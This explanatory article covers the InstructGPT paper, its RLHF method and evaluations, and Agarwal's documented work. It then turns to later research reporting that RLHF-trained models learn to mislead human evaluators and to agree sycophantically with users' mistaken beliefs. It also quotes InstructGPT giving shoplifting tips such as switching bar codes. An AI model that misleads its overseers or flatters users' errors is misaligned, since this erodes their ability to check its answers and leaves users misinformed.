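# Sandhini Agarwal and the InstructGPT paper on training language models with human feedback

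## The paper, its method and Agarwal's part in it

InstructGPT is a family of language models that the AI company OpenAI made by further training an earlier model, GPT-3, on answers people wrote and rankings they gave. Twenty OpenAI authors, including the policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal, described the work in March 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They wanted a model that does what its user asks, which GPT-3 often failed to do. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a language model to write answers that a second model scores highly, after that second model has learned to predict people's rankings.

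### Why GPT-3 did not follow instructions

GPT-3 learned only by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that came mostly from the internet. This task does not distinguish requests from other text. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well produce more requests of the same kind, for climate change or the big bang. That is a sensible prediction, since the original request could easily come from a list of similar ones, but it is useless as an answer. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing the task a user has in mind safely and well.

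The InstructGPT paper includes several such failures. In one, the prompt (the text a user gives the model) asks for a shopping list and then quotes a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 gave the recipe's next step, baking the dish for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT also began with the baking but then wrote the list, though most of its quantities were not in the recipe.

Users could get more out of GPT-3 by presenting a task as a document to complete, for example by writing out a few solved cases and leaving the last one blank. GPT-3's makers knew this was a workaround. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pointed out that their training objective gives every token equal weight, important or not, and forces the user to recast any task as a prediction problem. The possible remedies they listed included learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning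 with reinforcement learning, which is roughly what InstructGPT later did.

### What "aligned" means in the paper

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts in accordance with the user's intentions, including unstated ones. Someone who asks for a summary, for example, also wants it to be true. To apply this definition, they used three criteria from work that Amanda Askell and others published in 2021. The model should be helpful (it helps users solve their task), honest (it does not make things up or mislead) and harmless (it does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment).

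The researchers could measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness only approximately. Labelers, the paid contractors who wrote example answers and ranked outputs, had to guess what a user wanted from the prompt alone, and could guess wrong. Judging honesty requires comparing what a model states with what it believes. The researchers couldn't observe a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether its statements are true. Ouyang and colleagues make this substitution openly in the evaluation section of the NeurIPS proceedings version, where they define aligned models as "helpful, truthful, and harmless". For harm, labelers at first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text, and asked narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrates a protected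 class or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

The criteria can also conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. Labelers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less true or safe, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or loans. The researchers said that the later ranking reflected what they really cared about, and that training the model to follow it, for instance by teaching it to refuse, required design decisions they left to future work.

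### What is known of Agarwal's role

Agarwal is eighth of the twenty listed authors and is not among the nine marked with asterisks as primary authors. A note describes the paper as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, with Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike as team leads. When Lowe and Leike announced the models in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), they thanked Agarwal and the other co-authors by name but did not mention anyone's tasks.

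The GPT-3 paper is far more specific because it ends with a list of contributions. According to that list, Agarwal "conducted the fairness and representation analysis" and was one of ten people who wrote the paper. Jack Clark led the wider work on ethical impacts and advised Agarwal.

For that analysis, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. The male word was more likely for 83% of the occupations. The average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio was −1.11, and it fell to −2.14 when the opening described the worker as competent. If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically about three times as probable as female ones without the word "competent" and more than eight times as probable with it. They also scored the sentiment of words that appeared near each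 racial term, and "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven models tested. They warned that this measure also reflects history, since text about slavery is negative whatever the writer's attitude, and they called the whole analysis preliminary.

Agarwal's next published work at OpenAI concerned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that users can sort pictures into any categories they name. Agarwal was sixth of twelve authors on *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the model, and first author of *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a shorter study of its risks. For that study, the researchers had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces, and added labels such as "gorilla" and "criminal" to the demographic ones. CLIP put 4.9% of the images into a non-human category.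 The figure was about 14% for images of Black people and below 8% for every other racial group. CLIP was also especially likely to put people under 20 in the non-human and crime-related categories. Adding the label "child" cut those errors drastically.

So the harm depended partly on a list of labels that any user could write, and an accuracy benchmark would not have revealed it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it is wrong, and possibly dangerous, to call the more accurate model "better" without asking who will use it and for what.

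The Org's *Sandhini Agarwal*, an undated online profile that gives no sources, says Agarwal joined OpenAI in January 2020, worked on deployment planning and developed the company's first content filter. It also describes Agarwal as "leading" the bias analysis for GPT-3, but the GPT-3 paper, which is better evidence, says Agarwal conducted the analysis and Clark led the larger work that included it. Caltech's *CAIA Speaker Event* (2026) still gives OpenAI as Agarwal's affiliation.

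There is no record of what Agarwal did for InstructGPT, so no result or passage in the paper can be credited to Agarwal alone. Neither the main text nor the acknowledgements describe how the authors divided the work, apart from stray details such as a footnote about Lowe and Diogo Almeida each spending an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. Agarwal is an obvious candidate to have run the paper's version of the Winogender test, which the GPT-3 bias analysis also used, but this is a guess, and several co-authors could have done the same work.

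### The data

About 40 labelers supplied the human judgments. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who use its models through an API, an interface that lets them send text to a model the company controls.

Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, because it handled them badly, so at the start the researchers had few to train on and asked labelers to write some. Labelers made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts to fit the uses that applicants had described when they joined the API's waiting list. A first InstructGPT model, trained on this material, went to customers as a beta in early 2021, and what they typed into it became the main source of prompts for the later models. The researchers took text only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice told users that their prompts might be used for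 training. They capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered out personal information.

| Training step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

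Nearly nine in ten of the demonstration prompts therefore came from labelers. The count somewhat overstates their variety, because the researchers could build several training items from one instruction with several worked examples by changing which examples they included.

### Step one: supervised fine-tuning

Labelers wrote the answers they would want the model to give, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, much as it had been trained on internet text. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers ran through the data 16 times. The models began to overfit after one pass, according to the usual measure, which is the error in predicting answers held back from training. But further passes made people like the models' answers more, so the team continued training and chose among the candidate models by reward-model score.

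### Step two: the reward model

Ranking a few existing answers is quicker than writing a good one. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine outputs. A ranking of *K* outputs gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns one number, the score *r*. Its training minimizes the following loss, averaged over prompts:

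$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{(a,\,b)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a) - r_\theta(x,b)\big)$$

Here *a* is the answer the labeler preferred in a pair, *b* is the other one, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The sum runs over all the pairs from one prompt, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts a difference in scores into a probability.

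Suppose a labeler prefers the first of two answers, and the model scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler had preferred the second answer, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss would have been about 1.31. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and it adjusts the scores most when the model gave the preferred answer a low probability.

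The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. The researchers fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of 0.

When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer came up in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. It also took less computing, since nine answers need only nine scores, and subtracting these from one another gives all 36 comparisons. The researchers used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT models of every size, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted rankings better, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more computing.

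### Step three: reinforcement learning

In each episode of the last step, the language model receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, which the reward model scores without any human rating. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step ran for 256,000 episodes, so each of the roughly 31,000 prompts came up about eight times.

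The quantity that training maximizes has three parts:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

In this formula, π<sup>RL</sup> is the model being trained, with parameters φ, and π<sup>SFT</sup> is the supervised model it started from. Each gives the probability of a piece of text.

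The first part, *r*, is the **reward**, which pulls the model toward answers that labelers would probably rank highly. Using it alone is risky because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, and a model optimized hard against it can produce answers that score well but that no labeler would like.

The KL penalty, with β = 0.02, guards against this by lowering the model's reward as it drifts from the supervised model's answers. If an answer has 100 tokens, each twice as probable under the new model as under the old, the logarithm of the ratio is 100 × 0.69, or 69. The penalty is then 0.02 × 69, about 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between the two answers in the example above. People rated the models poorly both with no penalty and with β at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

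The last part, with γ = 27.8, is the **pretraining term**. It rewards the model for still predicting passages from GPT-3's original training text. Without it, the models got worse at some standard language tasks, a decline the researchers call an alignment tax. They tried to prevent this by raising the KL penalty a hundredfold instead, but that failed, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while the lost skills involved other kinds of text. The researchers call models trained with γ at 0 PPO and those trained with the pretraining term PPO-ptx. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx unless otherwise noted. The models that customers received in January 2022 were updated versions, trained on the same human data by what OpenAI called a slightly different method.

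The main ideas were a few years old by then. Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players in 2017, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, including Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano, applied the approach to summarizing text. InstructGPT adopted their reward model and KL penalty and widened the task from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type.

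Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second. Lowe and Leike inferred from the small scale of this training that it could not have taught the model much that was new. They thought it had "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had struggled to reach with prompts.

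## Controlled tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity

Lowe and Leike thought the training mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to access. If so, the gains should be clearest on ordinary instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models with human judgments and public benchmarks, and found a large gain in helpfulness, a smaller one in truthfulness, and less toxicity only when the prompt asked for respectful text.

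### Helpfulness

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose text they had kept out of training. Labelers compared several models' answers to each prompt. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time (95% confidence interval).

Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it often doesn't treat a prompt as an instruction. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples, selected for the highest reward-model score. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71 ± 4% of the time, down from 85% against plain GPT-3.

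Labelers also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. The paper's chart of this result compares the two indirectly, by each model's win rate against the 175B supervised model. The smaller model was better at doing what customers asked, but it was not more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of which sentence sensibly continues a passage, it got 55% right and the 175B GPT-3 got 78%.

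The test prompts may have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

A more serious objection is that the judges came from the same group of about 40 people who had supplied the training data, so their preference for InstructGPT might not extend to other people. To check this, the researchers hired labelers who had produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The team also split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time,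 compared with 50% for guessing.

This is decent evidence that the models had not just learned the quirks of particular labelers. It is much weaker evidence about people in general, because the new labelers came from the same vendors, though they skipped the screening test. Neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both could misread what a customer wanted in the same way.

Labelers also answered more concrete questions about each output. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and more often obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. It still made simple mistakes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the density of the ball. The researchers suspected they had caused this hedging by telling labelers to reward humility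 about uncertain matters.

### Public datasets and the alignment tax

To compare human feedback with another way of teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions, the researchers trained one 175B GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Both datasets are collections of existing language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than the supervised model trained on labelers' demonstrations.

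The likely reason is that FLAN and T0 focus on tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use of the API, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison therefore shows that training on FLAN and T0 was poor preparation for what OpenAI's customers wanted, but not that human feedback would produce better results on the tasks in those datasets. On some standard tasks, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3.

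This loss is called the alignment tax. The scores below are for 175B models with no solved examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP are sets of questions about passages, and their F1 score measures word overlap with a reference answer. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
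| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The pretraining term in PPO-ptx recovered most of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It did little for DROP, but the supervised model also scored low on DROP, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of the low score.

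PPO-ptx compared better with GPT-3 when the prompt included a few solved examples, matching it on SQuADv2 (69.9 against 69.8) and coming within two points on DROP. Part of the alignment tax may have come from the format of the answers, since a model trained to write full replies loses points when the test expects a bare phrase, and examples show it what to produce. The researchers had reduced the tax a good deal but had not removed it, which mattered to them because the tax gives people a reason to use the less aligned model.

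### Truthfulness

The clearest gain in truthfulness was on tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, such as summarizing an article. Labelers marked whether each output contained information that was not in the input. They found such information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's, a big improvement on work customers wanted done. The test measures only faithfulness to the given text, so a summary that repeats an article's errors passes.

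TruthfulQA tests whether a model's statements about the world are true. Many of its 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, invite answers based on common misconceptions. The main measure counts answers that are both true and informative, because a model could avoid false answers by always replying "I have no comment."

Ouyang and colleagues give different accounts of how much InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in giving true and informative answers. In the introduction to the March 2022 preprint, they write that it gave such answers "about twice as often". In the results section, which reports human ratings, they call the improvement "small but significant". In the introduction to the NeurIPS version, they write only "more often".

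Both versions thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, who had created TruthfulQA with the InstructGPT co-author Jacob Hilton, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. Those scores come from models trained to grade answers. By those scores, the 175B GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of the questions and the 175B InstructGPT to 69%. The 1.3B InstructGPT also scored higher than GPT-3 of the same size, 29% to 19%, but people rated it slightly worse, so for that model the automatic scores were wrong even about the direction of the change. The human ratings are better evidence, and they support describing the gains as "small but significant".

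The 1.3B PPO model, which lacked the pretraining term, did improve in truthfulness. The term, added to reduce the alignment tax, may therefore have made the smallest InstructGPT less truthful than it would otherwise have been. That would make sense if the original training text contained the misconceptions in question.

The benchmark's makers had selected some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage in any comparison. On the remaining questions, the PPO models were still significantly better than GPT-3, though the margin shrank by a couple of percentage points.

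### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave models the openings of sentences from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts and had them write the rest. An automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated 5,000 continuations, and labelers rated continuations of 1,729 prompts. The sample deliberately included many toxic openings, so the scores are higher than ordinary use would produce. These are the average automatic scores for the 175B models:

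| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect. The average toxicity score fell by less, about 16%. Labelers also rated InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about the same without it.

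The largest change was in how closely the models followed instructions. Telling GPT-3 to be respectful made no difference to its toxicity score, while InstructGPT's score moved a long way in whichever direction the instruction called for. The researchers call this obedience perhaps their models' greatest limitation, since in most cases the models follow an instruction even if it could lead to harm. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT suggested less closely watched parts of the store and switching bar codes.

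This behavior follows from putting helpfulness first in the training data. The researchers did not put harmlessness first because the model would then have to refuse some requests, and whether it should refuse depends on the application. For example, toxic text is harmful from a public chatbot but useful to someone building a toxicity detector. They wanted each customer to be able to adjust refusals, and they worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent requests.

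The researchers could prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests because judging an answer did not require deciding when a model should refuse. Labelers therefore graded InstructGPT partly by a standard it had not been trained to meet. I expect this had little effect on the 85% figure, because outputs with sexual, violent or denigrating content were too rare on customers' prompts to show significant differences between models. That rarity also makes the figure poor evidence of harmlessness.

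On bias there was no improvement. The researchers used Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which contain pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". They turned the model's probabilities for the two sentences into an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

A model that gives two options equal probability scores 1, and one that is certain of either scores 0. A score of 0.74 corresponds to a split of roughly 79 to 21. On Winogender, both the 175B GPT-3 and InstructGPT averaged 0.74. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3 rose to 0.80 and InstructGPT fell to 0.70, so InstructGPT became more biased by this measure. The measure is crude because it counts any strong preference as bias, including one against the stereotype. The researchers thought their models might simply have become more certain in general.

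### Whether human approval tracks truth

All of this training depends on labelers' approval, so it doesn't discourage errors they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes errors harder to catch.

Researchers trained small models on two tasks. For questions about long stories, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After RLHF, evaluators approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer more often after training. For the story task, the rate rose from 41% to 65% with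 a reward model built for that task, and from 47% to 70% with one built from general chat preferences. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

The experiment had serious flaws that weaken what looked like strong evidence against relying on approval. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the training code cut them to 482. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened story no longer contained what the model needed to find the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. Wen's team told the critics that this was intentional, since human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story. The critics replied that those judges had other aids.

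Chandna and colleagues then reran the story task with the general reward model, giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer setup but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model could not become more accurate, but it isn't the only reason the original result was so bad.

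They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that optimizing for approval creates some incentive to mislead. Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong answers. But the models that misled them had mostly been unable to learn the right ones, so we can infer little about ordinary RLHF from the size of the effect. InstructGPT's training was better in this respect because the researchers removed prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and the reward model received the prompt along with the answer. But when the facts were not in the prompt, the reward model still had nothing to check an answer against.

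Some false answers have a cause other than human approval. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper among evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, are harder because no pattern lets a model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

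Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a guess with even a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

The automatic TruthfulQA scores for the 175B PPO model overstate its performance, but they show a tradeoff between avoiding false answers and giving informative ones. With a plain question format, 75.5% of its answers were true and 75.2% were both true and informative, which is the main measure. With an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, 94.4% were true but only 58.8% were both true and informative.

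Human approval can also favor a particular kind of falsehood, the one the user already believes. Agreeing with it is called sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes it worse. They start from the model that ideal training with a KL penalty would produce:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

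Here π<sub>base</sub> is the model before this training and *r* is the reward. A larger β means stronger optimization here, but weaker optimization in the InstructGPT formula. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>. The odds of agreeing with the user rather than correcting them are therefore multiplied by the average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> over agreeing answers, divided by its average over correcting answers.

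Optimization pushes a model toward whichever answers the reward model favors. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before optimization, β is 1, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. Optimization raises the odds of agreement from 3:7 to about 8:7, so the model now agrees 54% of the time. If the correcting answers score one point more instead, agreement falls to 14%.

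That tendency comes from the labelers, but a few corrections they strongly prefer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. The kind of reward model InstructGPT used favors agreement when the average log-odds of labelers picking an agreeing answer over a correcting one is positive. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent, they win 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward model favors correction.

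To see how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. For each, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more answers, the result became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised predecessor.

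The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, and the experiment did not include InstructGPT's reward model, so they don't show that InstructGPT was sycophantic on a third of such questions. The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because people who share a misconception reward answers that repeat it. InstructGPT's labelers mostly ranked answers to strangers' prompts. If the conjecture is right, this gave InstructGPT some protection that training on users' own ratings would not provide.

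## Surveys and the question of whose preferences the models learned

A labeler who prefers a false answer to a true one has made a mistake, but many prompts have no single right answer, and reasonable people rank the replies differently. The reward model still gives each reply one score, and that score depends on who ranked the replies, who instructed the labelers and who wrote the prompts.

### The paper's own answer

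Ouyang and colleagues take up this question in the March 2022 preprint under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" Besides the labelers, they name the researchers and OpenAI's customers. The researchers, and through them OpenAI, influenced the models by writing the labelers' instructions and answering questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers' prompts largely determined which tasks the models were trained on.

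Customers don't always want what their users want. A company might like a chatbot that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, for example. OpenAI's customers also didn't resemble the public. For most of the project, the company admitted them from a waiting list that started with its employees, which tilted the group toward those employees' networks.

The researchers say they are not claiming that any of these people are the right source of preferences. They aimed to show that the method can align a model to a particular group for a particular use. They suggest models that can be conditioned on a chosen group's preferences, so that people with different values could use different models. They add that such models could still affect everyone else, and that somebody would have to decide which groups to represent.

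### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired the labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It chose them partly for how well their judgments matched those of its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own answers. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and listed the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. The researchers used this list in place of choosing people by background, which they said they could not legally do.

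Nineteen of the roughly 40 labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. In this sample, 22% is only about four people, and the labelers who didn't respond may have differed from those who did.

The labelers who answered the survey don't fit the common picture of a model trained on American tastes. That picture may be more accurate about the instructions they followed, since researchers at an American company wrote them.

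Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Labelers who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data agreed slightly more often, 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, so screening did not produce an unusually like-minded team. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons, so they usually could not tell whether a choice reflected a common view, a rare one or a mistake.

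### How a minority view can disappear

A simple calculation shows what RLHF can do with disagreement. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B, and a share *p* of labelers prefers A on every question. Two labelers picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.84 as the probability that a labeler chooses A. A reward model that learned this probability perfectly would score A higher than the other response by the log-odds, log(0.84/0.16) ≈ 1.66.

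The language model then trains against those scores. Leaving out the pretraining term, the theoretical optimum is the one Shapira and colleagues started from, written here for two answers and with β as in the InstructGPT paper:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi^{SFT}(A\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(B\mid x)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

With the paper's β of 0.02, the exponent is 1.66/0.02 = 83, and *e*<sup>83</sup> is about 10<sup>36</sup>. Even if the supervised model gave answer B 99% of the time, the optimal model would practically never give it, although one labeler in six prefers it.

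The small penalty causes this more than the voting does. If β were 1 and the supervised model gave both answers equally often, the optimal model would answer A 84% of the time and B 16%, matching the labelers' split. But users may not want a model that reproduces the split either. If 16% of labelers prefer a worse summary, nobody gains from a model that writes it 16% of the time.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Agreement varies across real questions, so 73% agreement overall could also come from unanimity on 46% of them and an even split on the rest. On the evenly split questions, the reward gap would be zero and the answer would depend on the supervised model's existing tendencies. PPO also stops well short of the theoretical optimum.

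The real reward models also learned the majority view imperfectly. Under the 84–16 assumption, a perfect one would predict a labeler's choice 84% of the time. In the cross-validation test, the reward models were right 72.4% of the time for labelers they had trained on, which implies that they matched the majority's preference on about 83% of questions. On the rest, they would reward the language model for giving the minority's answer.

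The reward models' accuracy on unseen labelers was 69.6%, slightly lower than on the labelers they were trained on. This doesn't show that the models captured minority views. A reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is judging it, so if every group of labelers contains the same minority, the model mispredicts that minority's preferences in both tests where they differ from the majority's.

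Much of the disagreement among labelers probably had little to do with values. They marked only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as asking for opinionated content, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. On the rest, they were more likely disagreeing about quality, length or tone. The researchers accepted that following the average labeler might be wrong when values were involved. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to labelers from that group.

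### Comparing models' opinions with polls

The calculation predicts that strong optimization leaves a model with one opinion where people have several. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found a model that behaved this way. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

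Their score for how well two sets of answers match, averaged over questions, is

$$1 - \frac{W(D_1, D_2)}{N-1}$$

where *N* is the number of options and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement along the scale that turns one distribution of answers into the other. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options. A model that always picks the second scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always picks the fourth scores 0. A near miss therefore costs less than a complete reversal.

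The table compares davinci, a model with no human-feedback training, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

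The RLHF model matched all of these groups less well, but the decline was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes. It also became far more certain, typically giving over 99% of the probability to one option. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but lacked the range of views within those groups. For example, it gave more than 99% of the probability to approving of Joe Biden.

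Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group helped a little but did not remove the gaps between groups. This was an early and discouraging test of the InstructGPT paper's suggestion that users might prompt one model to represent different people.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups resembling the InstructGPT labelers, who were mostly young and well educated. People over 65, whom all the models matched poorly, were missing from the labeler survey. The resemblance is suggestive, but OpenAI had not published who labeled the data for its commercial models, and Santurkar's team declined to conclude that the labelers were the cause. The political shift is especially hard to attribute to the labelers, since few of those who answered the survey were American. The researchers' instructions or the customers' prompts could have mattered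 as much.

Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model writes in conversation. Matching the public perfectly isn't clearly a good goal either, because the public holds some prejudices a model should not repeat.

### Asking people in many countries

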